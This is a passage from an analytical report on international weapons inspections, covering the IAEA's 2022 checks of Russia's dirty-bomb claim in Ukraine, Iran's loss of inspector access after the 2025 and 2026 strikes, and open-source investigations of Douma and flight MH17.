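That changed on 23 October, when Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu phoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts. Russia was losing ground at the time, and a Ukrainian advance threatened to trap about 25,000 of its troops on the west bank of the Dnipro river, according to *Six Days in October*, a study of the crisis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The United States, Britain and France called the dirty-bomb claim "transparently false" the same day. They added that nobody would be fooled if Russia used it as a "pretext for escalation".

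On 24 October, Lieutenant-General Igor Kirillov, commander of Russia's radiation, chemical and biological protection troops, told reporters that two Ukrainian organisations had instructions to build the bomb and that the work was "at the final stage", TASS reported. According to TASS's *Kiev may disguise dirty bomb as Russian weapons malfunction, warns top brass*, he thought Ukraine might pass the explosion off as the accidental detonation of a small Russian nuclear weapon. He added that monitoring stations in Europe would detect the radioactive isotopes. But a nuclear explosion also produces short-lived isotopes that old reactor fuel and hospital capsules do not contain, so data from the same stations would probably have shown that no nuclear weapon had exploded.

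That day Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, wrote to Secretary-General António Guterres that Russia would regard the use of a dirty bomb as "an act of nuclear terrorism" (Inquirer's *Russia brings Ukraine ‘dirty bomb’ claim to U.N* (2022)). The letter referred to two nuclear sites. Maxim Buyakevich, a Russian diplomat, named them three days later in the fullest statement of Russia's case, at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The first was the Institute for Nuclear Research in Kyiv, which has a research reactor and equipment for handling caesium-137 and strontium-90. The second was the Eastern Mining and Processing Plant in Zhovti Vody, which processes uranium ore.

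In *On dangerous provocations by the Kyiv regime*, Buyakevich (2022) argued that a dirty-bomb explosion would benefit Ukraine's Western backers by making Russia look irresponsible and opening the way for NATO to enter the war. He also cited President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's remarks in February about Ukraine's non-nuclear status. He suggested a conceivable motive for Ukraine and described equipment that both sites might well have, but he gave no evidence that anyone was using the equipment to build a bomb.

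On 24 October, Russia's foreign ministry published photographs that it said showed "Ukraine's capacities to create the 'dirty bomb'" (Asia News Network, 2022). Slovenia's government recognised one of them as a 2010 picture belonging to its radioactive waste agency, and the bags in it held old smoke detectors. Russia offered the public little other evidence, though the misused photograph does not prove the accusation false.

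Russia also raised the matter at a closed Security Council meeting on 25 October. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, told reporters afterwards that he did not mind "people saying that Russia is crying wolf if this doesn't happen" (The Nation's *Russia raises accusation at UN of Ukraine ‘dirty bomb’ plans* (2022)). On this view, if no bomb went off, Russia could say its warning had worked.

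Western governments had their own theory, which they could not prove. NATO's Secretary General suggested that Russia might be preparing a "false flag" attack, which it would carry out itself and blame on Ukraine. President Joe Biden said on 25 October that he did not know. An inspection of Ukrainian laboratories could test Russia's accusation but not the Western one, which concerned Russia's intentions.

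### From two sites to three

Ukraine asked the IAEA in writing to send inspectors. The Agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said on 24 October that inspectors regularly visited both sites in Russia's letter, and that they had been to one of them a month earlier and found no undeclared activity.

On 27 October, President Vladimir Putin also urged the IAEA to inspect Ukraine's nuclear facilities, according to Interfax's *IAEA inspection finds no sign of unregistered nuclear activity*. He said it should do so quickly and widely because Kyiv was doing all it could to cover its tracks. An inspection could not have disproved that claim, or the similar one Colin Powell made about Iraq in 2003.

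The Jerusalem Post (2022) noted that the IAEA said on 31 October that inspections had begun at two locations, but announced three days later that it had finished at three. The third was the Pivdennyi Machine-Building Plant in Dnipro, a rocket factory better known by its Russian name, Yuzhmash. The plant was not one of the two nuclear sites in Russia's letter, but the IAEA stated that Russia had made allegations about all three places and that Ukraine had sent "written requests", in the plural. In March, a Russian newspaper article that mentioned Yuzhmash had claimed that Ukraine had rockets ideal for delivering dirty bombs. Adding the plant let inspectors check a place where Ukraine might have mounted the material on a weapon, as well as two where it might have prepared it.

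The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022), a report to its Board, explains that inspectors used complementary access, the short-notice visits that Ukraine had accepted by bringing an Additional Protocol into force in 2006. The Agency normally decides when to make such a visit, but this time Ukraine, the state under suspicion, asked for it.

Inspectors measured neutron and gamma radiation. They paid particular attention to containers that could hold a strong source and to hot cells, which are shielded rooms where technicians handle highly radioactive objects by remote control. Anyone extracting caesium from spent reactor fuel would need a hot cell to survive the work. The Agency reported that Ukraine gave its inspectors unrestricted access and that they completed all their planned work.

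On 3 November the IAEA announced that it "did not find any indications of undeclared nuclear activities and materials at the locations". It based this conclusion on information from Ukraine and the results available by then, which did not yet include those from the samples.

### What dust can reveal

Environmental sampling is the IAEA's best way to detect nuclear work at a site that a government might have cleaned before a visit. Work with uranium or plutonium releases dust too fine to see, which settles in corners and ventilation ducts, and ordinary cleaning rarely removes it all. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, seal the cloths in bags and send them to the Agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria, which shares the analysis with laboratories in other countries.

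Analysts can dissolve a whole cloth and measure everything on it together, but this gives only an average. They can also pick out single particles, often about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measure the isotopes in each one with a mass spectrometer. In natural uranium, about 0.7% of the atoms are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. If a cloth picked up 999 particles of natural uranium and one particle of the same size enriched to 90%, the average would be about 0.8%, which is easy to overlook. Measuring the enriched particle separately would show that someone had handled weapons-grade uranium in that room or had carried traces of it in.

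This method works less well for dirty bombs. Cutting up spent fuel would contaminate a hot cell with plutonium and caesium that a laboratory could recognise, but a sealed radioactive capsule from a hospital leaves no dust unless someone opens it.

The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2023) gives the results for each site.

| Site | Why it came under suspicion | What the samples contained |
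|---|---|---|
| Institute for Nuclear Research, Kyiv | Research reactor; equipment for caesium-137, strontium-90 and spent fuel | Traces of nuclear material and radioisotopes, consistent with earlier samples and declared work |
| Eastern Mining and Processing Plant, Zhovti Vody | Processes uranium ore in large quantities | Natural uranium only |
| Pivdennyi Machine-Building Plant, Dnipro | Builds rockets | No nuclear or radioactive material |

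The laboratories also looked for high explosives and found none in any sample. A dirty bomb needs them, but IAEA inspectors have little reason to look for them on a routine visit. Radiation at all three sites had been at background level.

A research institute that works with radioactive isotopes will always have traces of them, so a positive sample from the Kyiv institute would have meant little by itself. The Agency could tell that these traces were ordinary because it had sampled the institute before.

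### The Board's resolution and Russia's answer

On 17 November the IAEA's Board adopted a resolution that welcomed Grossi's assessment. Most of what is known of the text concerns a separate dispute over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian troops had occupied since March. The resolution called on Russia to withdraw from the plant and give up its "baseless claims of ownership". Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IAEA does not find evidence of ‘dirty bombs’ in Ukraine* reports that 24 of the 35 members voted in favour. Russia and China voted against, and seven abstained, including India and South Africa. Because the resolution covered both subjects, the vote does not clearly show what those governments thought of the dirty-bomb finding.

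Russia's mission in Vienna called the resolution "unprofessionally drafted" and said it contained factual errors and went beyond the Agency's mandate. The mission was objecting to the Board's text, although The Jerusalem Post presented this as an attack on the inspectors' conclusion. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov did address the inspections, saying there were "probably no grounds to be satisfied" with what the IAEA had collected and that Russia would decide as more information came in. He did not say what the inspectors had missed or where else they should look.

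### What the inspectors could not rule out

Russia could have made a better case than Ryabkov did. It could have pointed out that Ukraine had about a week between the first warning and the start of the inspections, enough time to move a capsule of caesium by van, and that the inspectors visited three places in a country with 35 nuclear facilities under safeguards.

The most serious gap is that safeguards do not cover caesium-137 and strontium-90, the two isotopes that Buyakevich named. Safeguards are meant to stop states from making nuclear weapons, so they account for uranium, plutonium and thorium. Ukraine told the IAEA that it had about 5,000 radioactive sources in use in medicine, industry and research, many of them on private premises. Only a fraction were in the two most dangerous categories, but a single source from those categories might be enough for a dirty bomb.

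The IAEA helps governments keep such sources safe, but only when they ask, and this technical assistance is separate from safeguards. IAEA (2023) reports that its experts visited several places in Ukraine that store or use sources, including the Radon facilities in Kyiv and Kharkiv, to assess safety and security. They did not count every source in the country.

The inspectors searched hot cells and containers for strong radioactive sources as well as undeclared uranium. Their instruments would have detected a large, poorly shielded caesium source, because caesium-137 emits penetrating gamma rays. The instruments were less likely to detect strontium-90, which emits mainly beta particles that a thin layer of metal can stop.

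Safeguards were more useful for checking another part of the accusation, in which Kirillov and Buyakevich both pointed to Ukraine's spent reactor fuel as a source of material. The IAEA counts spent fuel and monitors it with cameras and seals, so a missing fuel assembly should show up in its records. The agency's checks were behind schedule at two reactors at Zaporizhzhia in 2022, but Russia controlled that plant.

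The finding is therefore strong evidence against Russia's allegation of advanced work at named institutes with particular equipment. It is much weaker evidence against the possibility that a small group was making a dirty bomb with a radioactive source stolen from a hospital, but Russia had not alleged that.

### Did the inspections change anything?

Russia's urgent warnings stopped on 28 October, according to CSIS. The IAEA announced three days later that inspections had started and published its finding three days after that, so the finding cannot have stopped the warnings. Russia may have stopped because Grossi had already said inspectors would go, but no Russian official is known to have given that reason.

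Several other explanations are possible. Shoigu called his Indian and Chinese counterparts on 26 October, and India's defence minister told him that neither side should use nuclear or radiological weapons. American officials later said that pressure from India and China helped deter Putin from using nuclear weapons. Russia also withdrew its troops from the city of Kherson by 9 November, which removed one cause of the crisis. CSIS does not mention the inspections.

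Russia's motive is unclear. CSIS lists five possibilities and thinks two of them fit much of the evidence: that Russia was preparing an excuse to use a nuclear weapon, or that its leaders sincerely believed the dirty-bomb claim. An analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, republished by The Moscow Times (2022), considers the first possibility and calls it "extraordinarily clumsy". If Russian leaders believed the claim, inspections were the right remedy, and Putin's request for them would make sense. If they were looking for an excuse, a quick negative report would have made it harder to persuade governments that had not already taken sides.

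Russia's ambassador to the United States repeated the accusation on 8 November, five days after the finding, according to Bunn, in *Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation, annotated*. CSIS found that later Russian references were occasional and lacked the coordination of October. The inspections probably contributed to that change, because anyone who accused the Kyiv institute again would have to explain why inspectors and several laboratories had found nothing there. This is an inference from that reasoning and the timing, and a Russian official who did not mind contradicting the IAEA could still repeat the story with few consequences.

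The IAEA's speed also helped. The UN had taken almost four weeks to report on Ghouta, even with a team already in Damascus. In Ukraine, the IAEA had a legal right of access, a willing host and earlier samples for comparison, and it published its first findings while governments were still arguing about the claim.

### Biological laboratories: nobody to send

In March 2022, Russia also claimed that Ukraine was developing biological weapons with American help, which no inspectorate could check. Some of the early evidence was absurd. Goldenberg and Potter describe a newspaper story that relied on a battered laptop supposedly belonging to NATO. A separatist leader in Donetsk said he had obtained it.

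The official Russian case started from a real programme, under which the US Department of Defense had been helping Ukrainian laboratories since 2005. The programme grew out of efforts to secure Soviet weapons, and Washington said it paid for safer storage and for tracking human and animal diseases. Russia asked why a defence ministry was funding public health, and why Ukraine had told laboratories to destroy dangerous pathogens when the invasion began. WHO said it had advised Ukraine to destroy the pathogens so that shelling could not release them.

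The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council in March that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. But the UN had no mandate to investigate whether one existed. The Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, whereas Russia was mainly alleging that Ukraine and the United States were developing them.

Russia therefore turned to the Biological Weapons Convention, which lets any member call a meeting to discuss a suspected breach. The members met in Geneva in August and September 2022, only the second such meeting since the convention took effect in 1975. The United States and Ukraine answered Russia's questions, which satisfied many delegations but not Russia. Because the members decide by consensus, they could not agree on a conclusion.

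In October Russia took its complaint to the Security Council, under an article of the convention that no state had used before. It proposed that a commission of all 15 Council members investigate. On 2 November, the day before the IAEA published its dirty-bomb finding, Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal would have failed even without the three votes against, because it needed nine in favour.

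Russia complained that Western governments thought the rules did not apply to them. Those governments did vote against an investigation, and in 2001 the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have provided inspectors for the convention. But the commission Russia proposed would not have been a substitute for an inspectorate, because it would have been a panel of governments that included both the accuser and one of the accused.

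Trained inspectors would also have had a harder task than the IAEA's inspectors had. A laboratory that diagnoses anthrax has good reason to keep anthrax, so finding some would prove little. Inspectors would have needed to examine research records, quantities and equipment, and to interview staff about the purpose of the work. In December 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to consider how to verify compliance, among other things.

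## Iran since 2025: inspectors shut out, and what lost access costs

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, saying Iran was close to making a nuclear weapon. IAEA inspectors had last seen Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium three days earlier, Firstpost reported. By early December 2026, Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites, and the IAEA could no longer tell other governments how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was.

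### What the IAEA reported

In November 2024, the Board asked for a full assessment of Iran's undeclared nuclear work. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May, named three places (Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad) where Iran had never credibly explained the presence of undeclared nuclear material and activities. The Agency judged that all three had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that Iran kept secret until the early 2000s. Iran replied that the allegations concerned past decades and that it had no undeclared sites or activities (Eghtesad Online, 2025).

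The IAEA Board's complaint was mainly about Iran's recent conduct, though it was fair to point out that the allegations were old. In a resolution of 12 June, the Board accused Iran of "sanitizing locations" and of failing to explain man-made uranium particles that inspectors had found (IAEA, 2025). It ruled by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time amounted to non-compliance, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

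The more urgent worry was the stockpile. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90% typical of weapons. Iran is the only member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons to have produced such material. About 265 kilograms of the stockpile was uranium-235, and the Agency's "significant quantity" for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of that isotope. The stockpile was therefore enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, a figure the Agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, has also given.

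### An imminent threat?

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, went well beyond these findings on 13 June, when he said that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its enriched uranium into weapons and could have a weapon within a year, perhaps within a few months. He called this "a clear and present danger" to Israel's survival. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, striking three nuclear facilities, and the fighting stopped two days later.

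Inspectors had already verified most of the uranium, but no neutral body had checked Israel's claim that Iran was working on a weapon. Grossi told CNN on 17 June that the Agency had no proof of "a systematic effort to move into a nuclear weapon". American intelligence chiefs had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. Grossi's statement does not refute Netanyahu's claim, because IAEA inspectors mostly look for nuclear material, while designing a warhead takes computers, explosives and engineers. But Israel published little of the intelligence behind the claim, so outsiders could not test it.

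Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, replied that Grossi's admission came "too late", after a biased report had given Israel its pretext. Press TV (2025), an Iranian state broadcaster, likewise said the attackers had used the Board's resolution to try to justify the strikes. Grossi replied that going to war was a political decision and that the Agency's report could hardly serve as a basis for it.

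The report cannot have caused the attack. Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, the month the Board asked for the report, and had originally planned to strike in April. A resolution adopted the day before the bombing could still have made the attack easier to justify. Using it that way was a mistake, because a secret programme that ended in the early 2000s is not evidence that Iran was months from a bomb.

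The Western governments behind the resolution present it as an attempt to give Iran more time. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they say the Board could have reported Iran to the Security Council at once but repeatedly put this off, until September 2026. That answers the charge that the Board was hasty, but not Iran's complaint that one of those governments had meanwhile bombed the sites it wanted inspected.

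### Eighteen months without access

The Agency itself suspended inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July 2025 Iran's president then signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. The IAEA's September report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which has the same title as its May report, describes the talks that followed. Iran offered to consider visits to undamaged sites case by case, and to negotiate over the damaged ones after it had reported on their condition. The Agency replied that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

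Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September. Grossi told the Board that inspectors went back to many of the undamaged facilities that autumn (IAEA, 2025). But Iran never delivered the report on its bombed sites that it had promised in Cairo. On 20 November the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

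Russia's delegation to the IAEA had argued the day before, in its *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation* (2025), that nothing in Grossi's latest report called for a new resolution. In hindsight this looks tactically sensible, since the resolution brought no new access and gave Iran an occasion to end the Cairo agreement. But there may have been little left to save. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran had already publicly declared the agreement void and had taken no steps to carry it out.

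In February 2026 the Agency saw regular traffic in satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to visit the tunnels and a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared shortly before the first attack. Inspectors had been due at the plant the day the bombing began. Iran replied that both places had been "subjected to illegal military attacks". The Agency could not check whether the plant had been attacked because it did not know exactly where the plant was.

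The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Agency again stopped its inspections and followed the damage to nuclear sites mainly through commercial satellite images and Iran's reports. Inspectors returned on 1 June, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

A ceasefire deal briefly seemed to offer inspectors more access. Washington and Tehran signed the 14-point memorandum in mid-June, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Grossi said it gave inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let them in, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, says the United States broke the memorandum and resumed its attacks within weeks.

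The Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, and three days later Iran let inspectors into Bushehr again. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) called the referral largely symbolic because Russia and China hold vetoes. Grossi appealed to Iran at a Council meeting on 27 October, without result.

In its report of 13 November, the Agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. It urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards readmitting inspectors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it* (2026) quotes Iran's reply, from the same report, that it would not discuss resuming inspections amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the American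 president to attack its nuclear facilities. Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board.

### Is inspection impossible?

*Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026), delivered just before the September vote, contains Iran's fullest defence. "We are simply unable to perform them," Najafi said of Iran's obligations. He cited two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that allow a state to suspend a treaty obligation when unforeseen events make it impossible to perform or radically change the circumstances. The Agency had withdrawn its inspectors because Iran was unsafe, so Najafi asked how Iran could guarantee their safety while the threats continued. He also said that the Agency had never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of material.

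Iran also has reason to be cautious because information given to inspectors could help someone choose targets. In May 2025 two inspectors took home some pages describing the interior of Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant. The Agency returned the pages within two weeks, called their removal an oversight and said they contained nothing that compromised security. The United States bombed Fordow the following month. No evidence connects the two events, but Iran barred both inspectors. In November 2026 it complained to the Agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed the need for confidentiality.

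Western governments answer by citing Grossi's statement that there is "no current technical reason" to keep inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). This is a weak answer to a fear of air raids, especially when it comes from the United States, which is making the threats. It responds better to Iran's claim that inspections are impossible.

That claim is hard to reconcile with Iran's conduct. Najafi said that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations, but the law of July 2025 explicitly suspended cooperation. The Agency counts 13 declared facilities that the 2025 attacks did not damage, and Iran admitted inspectors to many of them that autumn. Iran reported several attacks on the Bushehr site during the 2026 war, one of which damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, but inspectors still worked there in June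 and September.

Danger therefore does not explain why Bushehr is the only site open to inspectors. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, says Iran lets them in there at Russia's insistence. Iran also has least to fear from inspections at Bushehr, because the plant runs on Russian fuel enriched to only 4.5%.

### Continuity of knowledge

Inspectors measure uranium, seal its container and leave a camera running between visits. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the recording has no gaps, they can assume the contents are unchanged and need not measure everything again. The Agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". Its standard is to check highly enriched uranium at least once a month, because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon.

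When there is a gap in their records, inspectors have to start again with whatever the state shows them. Suppose Iran showed them 400 kilograms of its 60% enriched uranium. The missing 41 kilograms would contain almost exactly one significant quantity, enough for a bomb. It might be under rubble at Fordow, have leaked from a cylinder ruptured by bombing, or be in a hidden workshop. Some of it might never have existed, since inspectors had verified only 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms and estimated the rest. Weighing the 400 kilograms again would not show which explanation was right.

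Even if inspectors found 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, some doubt would remain. Iran also had about six tonnes enriched to no more than 5%, and if it had a secret enrichment plant, it could use some of that to replace missing 60% material. Inspectors would have to account for the whole stock of almost ten tonnes at once and investigate the Isfahan plant they have never seen.

The problem is worse for centrifuges. The Agency has had no access since February 2021 to the workshops where Iran makes their parts, so inspectors can count the machines Iran shows them but have no independent record of how many it built. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reported in May 2025, two weeks before the first bomb, that the Agency had lost continuity on centrifuges because Iran had removed its monitoring equipment. A September update under the same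 title (IAEA, 2025) treats that gap as permanent. Najafi blames the loss of continuity on the war, which is largely right for the bombed uranium stocks, at least for the first weeks, but not for centrifuges.

Inspectors can narrow gaps in the record with operating records, samples and interviews. In Iraq, UNMOVIC also dug up bombs that Iraq said it had destroyed, but it never accounted for them all, so Iraq could not clear itself of suspicion. Iran may face the same difficulty if it decides to cooperate fully, and it will have more to explain the longer it goes without checks.

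### Syria lets inspectors back in

Syria's new authorities, by contrast, have readmitted the OPCW since Assad's fall, and its inspectors have found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told its annual conference in November that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August 2026. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) described this as the first such destruction since 2014.

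The bombs show how much difference consent can make. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and was supposed to declare everything, but inspectors spent years questioning gaps in its declaration. The new government could let inspectors in and lose nothing, because every undeclared bomb incriminated the government it had replaced. Iran's leaders, by contrast, would have to answer for whatever inspectors found.

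The years of obstruction still led to a loss of evidence that the bombs cannot replace. Nobody performed autopsies in Douma, and Syria lost the cylinders while it had custody of them.

### How long each case took

The table counts days from the alleged attack or, if the dispute was about a threat, from the claim. For Iraq, the count starts at Resolution 1441 because the American and British claims built up over months. For COVID-19, it starts on 31 December 2019, when WHO noticed the outbreak. "Attribution" means a finding by an international body.

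| Case | Who consented | Days to access | Days to a finding | Days to attribution | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2002 | Iraq, under threat of war | 19 | 119, on the nuclear programme | Not at issue | Records of what Iraq had destroyed |
| Khan al-Assal, 2013 | Syria, after five months of argument | Never reached the site | 269 | None | Fresh soil and blood samples |
| Ghouta, 2013 | Syria and local rebels | 5 | 26 | None | Rocket parts that people had moved |
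| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | Syria, for an airbase only | Never reached the town | 86 | 205 | The crater, filled with concrete |
| Salisbury, 2018 | Britain, at its own request | 15 | 39 | None | None known |
| Douma, 2018 | Syria, with Russian escorts | 14 | 328 | 1,756 | Autopsies; later, both cylinders |
| COVID-19 | China, on negotiated terms | 20 for a brief visit, 380 for the joint team | Origin still unknown | Not at issue | Market animals, gone before testing |
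| Ukraine, 2022 | Ukraine, at its own request | 8 | 11 | Not at issue | None known |
| Iran, 2025 | Iran, for undamaged sites only | None at bombed sites after 540 | None | Not at issue | Track of almost ten tonnes of enriched uranium |

These cases differ too much for the averages to mean anything. Testing for caesium in a laboratory is easier than tracing a virus to an animal, and the Ghouta investigation was quick partly because the UN team was already in Damascus. Delay also destroys some kinds of evidence faster than others. Traces of sarin last for weeks in blood, and uranium hardly decays at all, but inspectors can lose track of where uranium has been within a day.

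Britain and Ukraine asked for inspectors themselves. Britain got findings in 39 days and Ukraine in 11, with no known loss of evidence. Both were confident of what the inspectors would report. Syria was just as keen on an investigation of Khan al-Assal, where it said rebels had gassed its soldiers, until other governments asked for the investigation to cover attacks in which Syria was the suspect.

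A guilty government may also consent to inspection if it expects a bad finding to do it little harm, so consent does not prove innocence. Syria's own forces were probably responsible for what happened in Ghouta, but it let the UN in within five days, when it was under threat of attack and knew that the team could not name a culprit. Inspectors will tend to get in fastest where they are least likely to find anything, so a clean report is more persuasive when the accuser has chosen the sites, as Russia largely did in Ukraine.

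### What a refusal shows

A government with something to hide has more reason to keep inspectors out, so a refusal should raise suspicion. But innocent governments also refuse fairly often, which makes a refusal weaker evidence of guilt. Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years when it had no stockpiles left. China withheld laboratory records, though American intelligence agencies judged that its officials had not known about the virus before the outbreak. Governments refuse because they fear espionage, resent the accuser, do not know what inspectors would find, or want something in return.

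A state's refusal to admit inspectors can show that it is in breach of an obligation, and it always means that nobody can vouch for the state. It does not show what the inspectors would have found, a distinction that should be hard to forget after the invasion of Iraq in March 2003.

Iran would be about equally likely to refuse access to its bombed sites whether it was hiding its uranium from inspectors or from American bombers. The undamaged sites are more informative, since Iran had let inspectors into many of them before the second war. The Agency's offer of 18 February 2026, ten days before that war, is also more informative. The Agency proposed to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran instead of at the plant, so no inspector would have had to go near a bombed site. But the Agency still did not know the plant's location in November, and Iran may have feared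 that the design papers would reveal it. Iran may also have been saving access to trade for something. In June it said that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. If so, the access Iran can offer loses value as it waits, because an inspection in 2027 could clear it of less than one in 2025 would have.

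## Open-source investigators as helpers and rivals

Inspectors took two weeks to reach the buildings in Douma, and they have still not reached Iran's bombed enrichment plants. Open-source investigators examine such places remotely. They are journalists, campaigners and amateurs who establish facts from public material such as videos, satellite images and databases. They do not need any government's consent, and they often publish before inspectors arrive.

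### Six videos from Douma

Bellingcat, an investigative group that Eliot Higgins founded in 2014, published its first analysis of the Douma attack on 11 April 2018, ten days before OPCW inspectors entered the town. Bellingcat's *Open Source Survey of Alleged Chemical Attacks in Douma* (2018) is a good example of open-source investigation because it is short and sets out every step.

The investigators began by collecting videos and noting when each had appeared online. Two videos, posted at 00:20 and 03:46 on the night of the attack, showed bodies inside an apartment building. The same woman with one sock pulled down and the same child in a striped top appeared in both, so the videos came from the same building. This let the investigators count 34 dead without counting anyone twice.

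The next step was to find the building. A third video showed people carrying bodies into the street past a distinctive doorway and window cage that also appeared in the first video. Two more showed Russian soldiers entering the same block, with enough of the surroundings visible to fix its coordinates. In the sixth, a rescuer on a roof filmed a yellow gas cylinder beside a hole, then turned the camera around. The view matched satellite images of the same address, which put the cylinder directly above the bodies.

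Fixing the time was harder. The attack came after sunset, so investigators could not use shadows, whose length and direction reveal the time of day if the place and date of a picture are known. Cameras store the time in a file's metadata, but social media sites usually strip this out, and an upload time shows only that a video existed by then. To time the attack, Bellingcat relied on local groups' reports and on aircraft spotters, who had seen two Mi-8 helicopters leave Dumayr airbase half an hour before it.

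Finally, the investigators found that the cylinder's metal fittings resembled those from earlier chlorine attacks. Bellingcat concluded that a helicopter had "highly likely" dropped a cylinder of what was probably chlorine. OPCW (2023) reached much the same conclusion almost five years later. Bellingcat also doubted the early reports of sarin, because a compressed-gas cylinder is an unlikely way to deliver a liquid, though only laboratory tests could settle that.

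Publishing the reasoning lets other people repeat it. Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs violent incidents as digital models, built both Douma sites in free software for the New York Times and posted the models online. *Chemical Attacks in Douma* (2018) describes how the group later rescaled the models to the OPCW's measurements and used them to check a diagram by Ian Henderson, the dissenting inspector. If the hole in the bedroom ceiling was the size the OPCW gave, Henderson had drawn the cylinder 1.48 metres long instead of 1.40, and only the shorter length matched the photographs.

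This weakened Henderson's argument that the cylinder could not have come through the hole. But Forensic Architecture conceded that the hole and the cylinder's position on the bed "do not easily align", and suggested that someone might have moved the cylinder. A sceptic can download the models and test these findings, which nobody outside the OPCW can do with its unpublished engineering reports.

### Flight MH17

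On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Local people had photographed and filmed a Buk, a mobile anti-aircraft missile launcher, on the roads that day. BBC's *MH17* reports that Bellingcat went through the social media posts of 200 soldiers and linked the launcher to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. The official investigators, led by the Netherlands, named the same brigade in 2018.

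In November 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in the MH17 case. The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) shows how the judges treated pictures from the internet. An unidentified person had taken two photographs of a smoke trail. The landscape showed that they were taken from a block of flats in the town of Snizhne, and the file was timed at 16:22, close to the time of the crash. A witness in another town, Torez, had also photographed the trail. Each set of pictures gave only a direction, and the two lines crossed just west of the village of Pervomaiskyi. Both lines were bearings on the same missile's trail, whereas the bearings from Ghouta came from two different rockets.

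The court did not rely on public pictures alone, and outsiders could not have obtained much of its other evidence.

| Evidence at the trial | What it showed | Could outsiders get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Photos and videos of the launcher | Its route towards Pervomaiskyi with four missiles, and its return with one missing | Yes |
| Photos of the smoke trail | Where the missile came from | Partly; forensic experts also examined one photographer's camera and memory card |
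| Intercepted phone calls | Separatists discussing a Buk on its way to "Pervomaiske" | Only the calls that officials released |
| Phone mast records | The phones of those moving the launcher followed the same route | No |
| A protected witness from the separatist side | Saw the launch and then the launcher | No |
| Metal from a crew member's body and the wreckage | The weapon was a Buk missile | No |

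Meduza's *Flight MH17 trial concludes with guilty verdicts and sorrow* (2022) reports that Russia's defence ministry called many of the photos and videos "fakes". The judges replied that nobody could have fabricated so much evidence of so many kinds so quickly without leaving a trace. They could not have been as confident about a few internet videos. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for shooting down Flight MH17. FlightGlobal explains that the court did not need to decide exactly who had fired, because Russia was responsible for the actions of both its own soldiers and the separatists.

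### Ahead of the inspectors, and sometimes wrong

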